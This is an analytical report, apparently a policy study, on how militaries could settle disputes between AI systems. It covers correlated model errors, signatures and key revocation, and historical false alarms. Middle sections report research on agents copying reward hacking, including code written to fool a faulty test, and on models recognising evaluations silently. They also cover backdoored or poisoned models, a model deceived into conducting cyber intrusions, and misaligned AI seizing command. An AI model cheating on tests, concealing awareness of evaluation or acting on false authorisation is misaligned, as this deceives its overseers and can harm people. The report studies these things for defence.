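Here *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Kohli's nine models came from seven model families and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, where "wrong" means differing from the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves.

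A vote can also reject a correct answer that one of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Sometimes no model has the correct answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models in a pool from 21 providers failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. That is only 17 problems, so the rate is uncertain, but it was more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

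These results are compatible with the coding experiment, where voting succeeded because the programs were almost always right and many failures were specific to one program, so two others could outvote it. Voting helps much less when a case is hard for every model, which is the kind of case an enemy tries to create with a decoy. However, none of the question-answering studies used military data.

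### Misconduct that spreads between agents

Systems that fail independently when tested separately may begin to fail together once they read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test. They could pass that test only by writing code to fool it, which the instructions forbade.

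When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents on teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating marked as accepted in that record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where the record didn't mark any work as accepted. In those networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

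Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating when the record had not already marked the cheat as accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid's study gives a reason to doubt a vote among agents that share a log or a chat channel, since two of them may agree because one has read the other's output. However, the study examined cheating on a programming test, which is very different from falsely accusing another system, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The warnings in the experiments were true, but agents that readily change their behaviour after a true warning might do the same after a false one, and a rogue system in a mutual accusation would send a false warning.

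### What would make a third opinion independent?

Two systems can look separate on an organisation chart and still depend on the same parts. The faults in this table are invented.

| Shared part | How one fault could mislead both systems | What separation would require |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Rough seas distort the radar picture that both use | A different kind of measurement, such as a camera or a patrol aircraft |
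| Data | Both models learned from photographs that mislabel a type of fishing boat | Separate collections, labelled by different people |
| Model | Both developers started from one base model with a hidden flaw | Different base models, neither trained on the other's output |
| Supplier | One company sends a bad update to both | Different companies that release updates at different times |
| Network | An intruder alters messages on the link that serves both | Separate links, with each system recording its judgement before it sees the other's |

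Even if all five were separated, the two systems would still share a specification. If their designers follow the same mistaken rule about what counts as an intruder, both may wrongly flag the same system.

Proving that separation has worked is also hard. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must be extremely reliable. For example, if two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases, independent failures would coincide once in 100 million. Engineers would need several hundred million tests to check that figure, and no armed force has that many realistic attacks to test with.

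A force may have to accept a less accurate system to get an independent one, and this can be a reasonable trade. Suppose two systems are each wrong 10% of the time and a third is wrong 30% of the time, all independently. A majority vote among them is wrong 6.4% of the time, only slightly more often than the 5.8% for three systems that are each wrong 10% of the time but share half their errors.

### Several suppliers are not several judgements

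The Pentagon has said it wants several AI suppliers. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports the explanation that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave on a podcast in March 2026. After the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the operation. Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Michael wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a task during the next operation. He also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model". The department then reached agreements with OpenAI and xAI and sought one with Google. Michael said he wanted all of them on the same terms "because I need redundancy".

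Having several suppliers deals well with the first of those worries, because staff can switch to another model if one company withdraws its own. It also offers some protection against poisoning, since a developer who sabotages one company's model doesn't automatically sabotage the others. But a spare model gives a second opinion only if somebody runs it on the same question, using data that does not all come through Maven.

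Research on pairs of models suggests that a different company name is worth less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge true and false claims, and measured how often two of them accepted the same false one. The chance of this depends on each model's error rate, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the correlation *r* between their errors:

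both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

With one way of reading the models' judgements, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, this difference would reduce the chance of a shared error from 4.2% to 3.3%. Fully independent models would reduce it to 1%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a similarly small drop, from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families.

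Few studies of this kind have directly tested the models of the Pentagon's chosen suppliers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared one OpenAI model with three from Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got the same six wrong. The sample is too small to show much. Officials could choose a second supplier on better evidence if they tested the models on a large set of military cases with known answers and counted how often each pair failed on the same case.

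### Inspecting the two systems

If a vote can't be trusted, investigators can inspect the accused systems themselves, probably starting with the logs. To be useful, logs must be stored where neither system can change them, such as on a separate machine that copies every message and allows no deletions. The Lufthansa case suggests that they should also include the raw sensor data. Such a record could show that the cyber-defence agent tried to disconnect the battle-management system ten minutes before any sign of an intrusion.

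An inspection might not show why the systems disagree. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a hypothetical system that keeps correct authentication logs and exchanges confirmations with an ally's command system, while its internal reasoning discounts the ally's messages and moves towards a pre-emptive strike. An investigator who read only the external record would find nothing wrong.

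Engineers can also test how each system behaves by isolating a copy and giving it situations with known answers. They can replay the hour before the dispute, or plant a fake intruder and see which system reports it. But a copy in a laboratory may pass even when the deployed system is faulty, because the fault lies in the live data feed or because the model has detected that it is being tested.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides direct evidence that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. It describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. A second model then tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone, which rewards the translator for including what matters. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the translations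 revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being evaluated but did not say so.

A tool like this could help settle a mutual accusation because it might expose a plan that appears in no log. But the translator starts out as a copy of the model it inspects, so a flaw in that model could carry over to the translator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and a military investigator would need to do the same. A force that rents a closed model would also need the company's cooperation, since reading internal activity requires access to the model.

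Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved away from trying to explain them completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's monitoring already includes tools that read models' internal activity, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

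Reading two models' internal activity doesn't make their errors independent, either. When Gorbett and colleagues used this activity in place of the models' written answers, the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from better accuracy, and the remaining errors were at least as correlated as before.

Even a developer with full access to its own model may not be able to give a firm answer. In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the evaluation group METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods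 would detect a higher risk. A headquarters would need an answer about one particular system, and would probably have less access to it than the developer does.

### Restoring both systems

Commanders may not have to identify the rogue system if they can restore both from copies saved before the trouble began and kept offline. If an intruder or a bad update caused the fault, restoring both systems removes it from whichever one had it.

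To help decide whether this is worth doing, engineers can quickly compare a digital fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved version. If they differ, somebody has changed the model. If they match, the model is the one that the force approved, but it could still be rogue.

The restored systems also need to start without their recent memory. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. Wiping a system's recent memory may therefore remove some of what it picked up from others, but it also erases whatever a sound system had learned about the battle.

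Restoring the two systems from saved copies cannot remove a flaw already in those copies, such as a harmful goal from training or a hidden trigger. It also leaves the force without either system while they reload, unless the force can restore them one at a time and manage without reports from the one being restored. If each system again reports the other as faulty after a clean restart, a recent change to either model becomes a less likely explanation, and investigators should look for an older flaw or a problem in the data both receive.

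## How can a machine tell a legitimate order from a false one?

While engineers inspect or restore two systems that have each flagged the other as unreliable, the units below those systems still receive orders. In an earlier example, a drone squadron received one order to hold position and another to destroy a bridge, and both passed authentication. Whether the squadron should obey either order depends on four separate questions.

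| Question | Does a valid digital signature answer it? | What else the squadron needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the order? | Partly. It shows that somebody used the sender's key. | Confidence that nobody has stolen the key or taken over the sender |
| Did anyone alter it on the way? | Yes | Nothing more |
| Did the sender have the authority to give it? | No | An up-to-date record of who may order what |
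| Is it lawful and sensible? | No | Knowledge of the situation, and somebody able to judge it |

Authentication confirms who sent an order and that the message was not altered, and engineers know how to do it well. A dispute between two AI systems is more likely to be about whether the sender had the authority to give the order and whether the order is sensible, which a digital signature cannot certify.

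### What a signature proves

The simplest kind of authentication uses a shared secret. If headquarters and the squadron have the same codebook, the squadron can check that a message contains the right code. But anyone who captures the squadron's copy can forge orders to every unit that uses the same book. Digital signatures avoid this with a pair of keys. Headquarters keeps a private key for signing orders and gives every unit a public key that can check signatures but not produce them.

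A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works. Headquarters picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. The public key is 33 together with the exponent 3. Because headquarters knows the two primes, it can calculate the private key, which is the exponent 7. It first multiplies (3 − 1) by (11 − 1) to get 20, then finds a number that, when multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20. The number 7 works because 3 × 7 is 21.

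1. Software at headquarters reduces the order "hold position" to a short number called a digest. Suppose the digest is 4.
2. Headquarters raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
3. The squadron raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest of the order it received, so it accepts the order.

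If an enemy changes the order to "destroy the bridge" and the new digest is 5, the squadron's calculation still gives 4, so the squadron rejects the order. To sign the new order, the enemy needs the private exponent, which anyone can work out after splitting 33 into 3 and 11. But real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, and nobody has publicly shown how to split one.

The squadron also has to know that the public key belongs to headquarters. A certificate links the key to a name and is signed by an authority that the squadron already trusts. That authority may need a certificate too, and the chain ends at a root key, which technicians install in the equipment before it deploys. Trust in every certificate in the chain depends on the human decision to install that root key.

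### If the mathematics fails

AI has begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind such methods. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affects no system in production. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can verify such an attack by running the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and checking whether it recovers keys and signs messages of the tester's choice. An enemy who could recover a commander's key in a military signature scheme could sign any order in that commander's name.

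Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings concern signatures, encryption or both, or whether any armed force relies on the affected cryptography. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they say the findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

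Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move to those standards faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use, but warned that the advances, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption.

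Otto linked the warning to papers that Anthropic had just published on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Those papers report no practical break, but they left the company "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. According to the joint statement, the government had been referring to the unpublished findings, which are unrelated to the lattice papers.

Armed forces may be slow to switch to quantum-resistant algorithms. New American national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027, and the federal government must complete the change by 2030. The NSA also told operators to identify equipment they cannot patch. It warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. A missile whose signature check is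 built into a chip could stay in service for decades.

### Old orders and cancelled keys

An enemy who cannot forge an order may be able to record a real one. Suppose headquarters signs an order on Monday to destroy the bridge. On Thursday, when friendly troops are crossing it, the enemy transmits the recording. The signature is still valid because nobody has changed a word. Engineers have several defences against this, called replay protection, and each has a weakness:

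- Headquarters can number its orders, and the squadron can reject any number that it has already passed. But if the enemy blocks order 42, "hold position", the squadron keeps acting on order 41 and sees no gap until order 43 arrives.
- Each order can carry an expiry time. The squadron then needs an accurate clock, and a long mission may outlast the order.
- The squadron can send headquarters a random number and accept only a signed reply that contains it. This proves that the reply is new, but it requires a two-way link, and transmitting may give away the squadron's position.

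A force also needs a way to revoke keys it no longer trusts. It can let certificates expire or circulate a list of revoked ones, but an enemy may be able to block the list. *Building secure distributed applications the DECENT way* (2020), which describes a framework for running software on untrusted machines, proposes that each component regularly fetch the list and shut itself down if it gets no answer. The framework's prototype did not yet include this feature. In a war, this rule would let an enemy disable units by jamming the link, but without it a unit might keep obeying a sender whose key headquarters had revoked hours earlier.

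Revoking an agent's key does not stop work the agent has already passed to another system. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a job in another system's queue. The job can still run after the agent's controllers cancel the task, revoke the credential and see that the agent's process has ended. In a military version, a rogue agent requests an artillery strike at 14:03, headquarters revokes its key at 14:05, and the guns fire at 14:10.

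Zhu and Wang propose that every system able to act on the old authority set up a barrier against it, and that a coordinator account for every message still in transit. In their tests, three runs without barriers let a late job through, while two runs with them blocked it. The protocol cannot recall a shell that has already been fired, and if evidence is missing, it reports the result as indeterminate, however long the coordinator waits.

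Headquarters can also revoke too much authority. If a refuelling agent works for both the air force and the navy, revoking all its authority because the air force's system went rogue would leave ships without fuel. *VERA* (2026), a design for revoking authority among AI agents, keeps such an agent running as long as it still has authority from another valid source.

Some orders cross with a revocation of the sender's authority, so that neither sender has seen the other's message. *GUARDTs* (2026) deals with data that many computers edit without a central server. Its rule cancels any action that crosses with the revocation of its authority and keeps only those that clearly came before. Otherwise, a revoked user could pretend to have acted earlier. But the rule also cancels honest actions by people who had not yet learned of the revocation.

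### Nuclear codes, two-person rules and locks

Nuclear forces need to obey a real order, even during an attack, and never obey a false one. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. The American requirements that Shanahan lists include both: nuclear command and control must be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring.

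According to public accounts, the American procedure uses codes at two levels. The president carries a card of codes and reads one to officers at the Pentagon as proof of identity. The officers then send the launch crews a short coded message. In a missile launch centre, two officers take a sealed code from a safe and compare it with the one in the message. If the codes match, they turn their keys together, using switches too far apart for one person to operate alone. Normally a second crew in another launch centre must do the same before any missile takes off.

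The two-person rule behind this procedure forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its codes. Many American weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. The lock strengthens negative control but somewhat weakens positive control, because the weapon stays locked if everyone who has the code is dead. Britain has no such locks on its submarine missiles, so a crew could fire them without a code from outside.

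None of these measures tests whether the order is wise. An American president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and the two-person rule protects against a rogue crew. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how a crew could know that its order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

Nuclear practice is also hard to copy in a force that relies on AI for everyday command. Nuclear orders are rare and short, so people can compare them character by character. A battle-management system may issue hundreds of instructions an hour. Software could check them, but two copies of one model are a poor substitute for two officers because both copies can easily make the same mistake.

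### Two valid keys and two opposite orders

Suppose headquarters has given a battle-management system and a cyber-defence agent equal authority to direct the squadron and to revoke the keys of compromised software. At 14:02 the battle-management system signs an order to destroy the bridge and revokes the agent's key. In the same minute, the agent signs an order to hold position and revokes the battle-management system's key. The squadron receives all four messages, and every signature is valid.

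The battle-management system and the agent have each sent an order revoking the other's authority. A revocation counts only if its sender still had authority, so exactly one of the two revocations is valid. The signatures fit either possibility equally well. A traitorous Byzantine commander would have signed contradictory orders, but neither system has.

If the two systems swapped names, the squadron would have the same kind of evidence, so no rule based only on signatures can favour one of them. Headquarters has to choose a tie-breaker before the dispute begins, because any new rule that either system sends afterwards is another signed message from a disputed source.

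Adding a third system with the same powers may make matters worse. If A revokes B, B revokes C and C revokes A, no outcome is consistent. If A's revocation of B stands, B's revocation of C fails, so C's revocation of A stands and A's revocation of B fails.

Designers of messaging and document-sharing software have the same problem. Ink & Switch's *Tenfold* asks what should happen if a document's only two administrators revoke each other and one is malicious. The DECENT framework forbids revoking a revoker, partly because it would be unclear which of two should win. Dougal (2026), in *ERA*, calls this the Duelling Admins problem and compares several ways to resolve it. Applied to the squadron, they would work like this:

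| Rule | Result | How a rogue system could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The senior system wins | The ranking that headquarters set in advance decides | If the rogue is the senior system, the junior one can never remove it |
| The earlier timestamp wins | The times that the two systems wrote on their messages decide | It can write a false time |
| A majority of systems decides | The other systems vote on which revocation came first | It can create extra accounts to vote for it |
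| Both revocations count | The squadron loses both systems | It can remove a sound system by sacrificing itself |
| An outside arbiter decides the order | The revocation that reached the arbiter first stands | It can strike first |

In the messaging networks that Dougal studied, each message lists the earlier messages that its sender had seen. An administrator who has just lost authority can retaliate with a revocation that leaves the message removing that authority off the list, as if it had not yet arrived. The resulting record is identical to one in which two honest administrators each sent a message before receiving the other's on a slow network. Because the record can't be used to distinguish these cases, Dougal concludes that the answer has to come from outside it, and proposes an arbiter that regularly announces which messages it has received. Any message that it has not yet announced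 ranks later.

This would stop a revoked system from altering the record of earlier events, if the arbiter is honest and the units can reach it. But the arbiter establishes only which revocation came first. If the rogue system issued its revocation first, the arbiter would confirm the removal of the sound one.

#### Putting people above both systems

A force can avoid a deadlock between two systems of equal rank if senior officers hold a root key, stored offline, that outranks both systems and that neither can revoke. *Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment* (2013) describes a similar ranking, in which a "strong" revocation by a dominant grantor also cancels permissions that others granted. Matrix, the messaging network that Dougal works on, has introduced a "Creator" role that nobody can take away.

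With a root key, the officers could sign an order at 14:10 that suspends one system or both, and the squadron would know which message to obey. The officers would still have to decide what to sign, and they may have no better evidence than the 72% and 28% figures from the earlier example. A root key is also a new target, because anyone who steals it can command both systems, and the force has no higher key to revoke it with. After a theft, technicians might have to replace the root key in every piece of equipment by hand.

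Requiring several officers to sign an order makes a stolen key less dangerous, but the force then has to reach enough of them. As an invented example, suppose each officer's key has a 1% chance of being in enemy hands and each officer has a 20% chance of being out of reach, all independently.

| Signatures required | Chance that the enemy has enough keys | Chance that too few officers are in reach |
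|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 36% |
| 2 of 3 | about 0.03% | about 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | about 49% |

Requiring any two of three officers to sign protects better against theft than relying on one officer, and it keeps the root key usable more often. Requiring all three gives the best protection against theft, but the root key would be unusable half the time. Having several officers helps less if they work in the same building or use the same network. It may not help at all if all three read a briefing written by one of the accused systems, because three honest officers could then sign the same wrong order.

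### A genuine order from a compromised sender

A rogue system that still holds its own key can issue orders that pass every check without forging anything. The right response depends on what went wrong. Headquarters can issue a new key if an intruder copied the old one, but if the intruder controls the machine that signs the orders, the intruder gets the new key too. New keys also would not remove a hidden trigger from a tampered model, or help if, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn, spoofed sensor data led a sound system to misidentify a target.

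An enemy can also get an AI agent to act on a false claim about who authorised its task. Burak Oktenli, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a cyberattack of this kind that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers told a model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations, with people stepping in at only a handful of points. The attackers did not have to forge a commander's signature, because the model acted on their account of the task.

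Oktenli argues that safeguards inside a model share its blind spots, so the decisive check on authority should sit outside the model, at the point of action. Running the check on hardware that the model does not control would make it harder to bypass. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if no authorisation arrived. It could still move a sensor or collect more data on its own. The squadron's weapons would stay locked until they received a signed authorisation to attack that particular bridge, regardless of the agent's assessment.

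This is a good answer to deception by conversation, though Oktenli's article is a proposal and reports no trial. Oktenli also points out that an agent can do serious harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. A check on single actions would miss this. The outside check also has to accept somebody's authorisation, so if a rogue battle-management system has the authority to approve strikes, its approvals will pass.

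### Who checks the commander?

Strong authentication makes a force more obedient to whoever controls the top of the chain. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an October article from the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that automation could make this much more dangerous. In a human army, an order such as "take and hold this island" passes through many people, who break it into smaller and smaller orders. Any of them can question it, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. This limited independence keeps a corrupt order from spreading automatically.

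Torges expects automation to remove that independence one level at a time. A pilot might direct several drones that replace human wingmen. A lead drone could take the order "suppress the air defences in that sector" and divide the work among the others, and another system could direct several lead drones. In the extreme case, one person commands a network that carries out every instruction. A foreign hacker, an insider planning a coup or a misaligned AI system that captured that position would control the whole force. The risk rises long before that point, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

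Armed forces may move in this direction without intending to concentrate power, because automation could provide more capability at lower cost and competition with rivals may push them to adopt it faster. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, expects autonomous weapons to be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*.

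Torges takes three safeguards from nuclear practice. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires authentication and well-protected systems. Containment limits how much of the force one compromised system can reach. Soundness of command checks the orders themselves, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality. Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control. But soundness restricts what commanders can do, and introducing it usually requires their agreement.

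American nuclear practice supports this prediction. It includes elaborate protections against forged orders and disobedient crews, but it doesn't require anyone else to approve a launch the president orders.

Commanders may also resist these checks for practical reasons. A second approver could be dead or out of reach when an attack arrives. An enemy could exploit a machine's authority to refuse orders, for example by planting false reports that an ammunition depot is a hospital. Two systems may also accuse each other of being rogue and refuse each other's orders. A system that refuses is protecting the force if its accusation is correct, but otherwise it is disobeying a legitimate order.

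Giving a machine only narrow grounds for refusal avoids some of this trouble. An artillery system could refuse to fire on a marked hospital without having to judge whether its commander is rogue. Such a rule would not help the drone squadron, because destroying the bridge and holding position could both be lawful orders.

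## What happened in past cases when warnings or automated instructions conflicted?

The drone squadron with two valid and opposite orders is an invented example, but people had to choose between contradictory warnings and instructions long before current AI. Five cases from 1979 to 2003 left enough evidence to compare what conflicted, how long people had to decide, what resolved the conflict and what changed afterwards. Official investigators examined four of them in detail. The evidence for the fifth, from the Soviet Union, comes mostly from the recollections of the people involved.

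### False missile attacks at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, collected data from satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and from radars that track the missile. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, its backup, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers.

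On 9 November 1979, U.S. warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating such an attack had been running in a test of NORAD's computers, and that the simulation somehow reached the live displays. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers established that the attack was not real because the satellites and radars had detected no launch.

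Accounts differ on how long NORAD took to recognise the error. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reported in 1985 that NORAD realised and corrected it in only three minutes. But records in another National Security Archive posting indicate that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. NORAD later built a separate facility so that engineers could test software away from the live system.

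The alarms of June 1980 were closer to a dispute between systems, because different screens showed different things. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed them for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose officers had no sign of any launch. SAC nevertheless sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

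Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided that the data were false because the sensors had detected no missiles, the missiles on the screens didn't match any pattern expected of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensors because they received data on submarine-launched missiles both directly from the sensors and through NORAD's computers, and all the false warnings came through NORAD.

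The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that put NORAD's messages into their final form. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its officers could truthfully report that there was no attack without knowing that their own equipment was reporting one.

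The fault returned on 6 June, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the source. Bomber crews started their engines again. According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, engineers had modified the software after the first alarm to recognise a repeat, but it did not do so immediately.

NORAD then changed the format of its line checks and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC had previously instructed its duty officer to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. It now required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first.

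In the best-known story from these alarms, a military assistant called Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when the assistant called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

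#### Did the system work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. These people also had a lot of practice. In the first half of 1980, the command posts held 2,159 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, or about twelve a day.

But Hart and Goldwater also noted "an air of confusion" after officers had decided the data were false. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The senators asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same alarms could have ended much worse during a political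 crisis or a Soviet missile test.

This objection is strong because two of the officers' three grounds depended on the false attack looking implausible. A chip that inserts 2s at random does not produce a believable attack, but a system trying to deceive the officers might. Only the direct line to the sensors would still have helped, provided the deceptive system could not reach it.

GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985 testimony from Congress's audit office, reported that NORAD had addressed the causes of the false warnings but that false events had continued.

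### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and they had only minutes to decide on a response.

The conflict was between the computer's report and Petrov's idea of how a nuclear war would start, not between two machines. He later told interviewers that he had expected a first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground-based radars could not yet detect missiles at that distance. About five minutes after the first alarm, he reported it as false. The radars later detected nothing, and investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight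 on high clouds as launches. Engineers then changed the system to cross-check its satellites.

Petrov reasoned informally along Bayesian lines. He thought it unlikely that Washington would attack with only five missiles, and one report from an unproven system was not enough to change his mind. This was sensible, but he later put his confidence at about even. Because his argument relied on the reported attack being small, it would not have helped him identify a false warning of 500 missiles.

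The evidence does not show that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, although that is the popular version of the story. He could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report. Soviet records that might help answer that question have not become public.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military aircraft used. The crew of the Vincennes mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

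The ship's computer system, Aegis, had the right data. Its magnetic tapes show an aircraft that climbed steadily and continuously transmitted a civilian identification code, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. Data and testimony from another American ship, USS Sides, match the tapes. But the crew concluded that the aircraft was flying at fighter speed and descending towards them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

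The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains how the airliner was mistaken for a military aircraft. Military aircraft can transmit a code called Mode II, and both military and civilian aircraft transmit Mode III. An operator picked up a Mode II signal from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and attributed it to the airliner taking off. Aegis soon also detected the airliner's Mode III code, but this did not correct the mistake because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both codes.

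The officer coordinating air defence then had a sailor check the civilian flight schedule. The sailor found no match, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The check was sensible, but the lack of a match made the wrong identification look more certain.

The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, whose formal inquiry was published as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), could later replay the data without that time limit. Rogers relied on what officers told him, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted one of them for not adequately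 verifying that information. The Navy later looked for clearer ways to display altitude changes and began a research programme on decisions under stress.

Petrov was right to doubt a machine, but the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to read theirs more carefully. The two cases don't support a general rule that people should overrule machines, or the reverse.

### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, 2003

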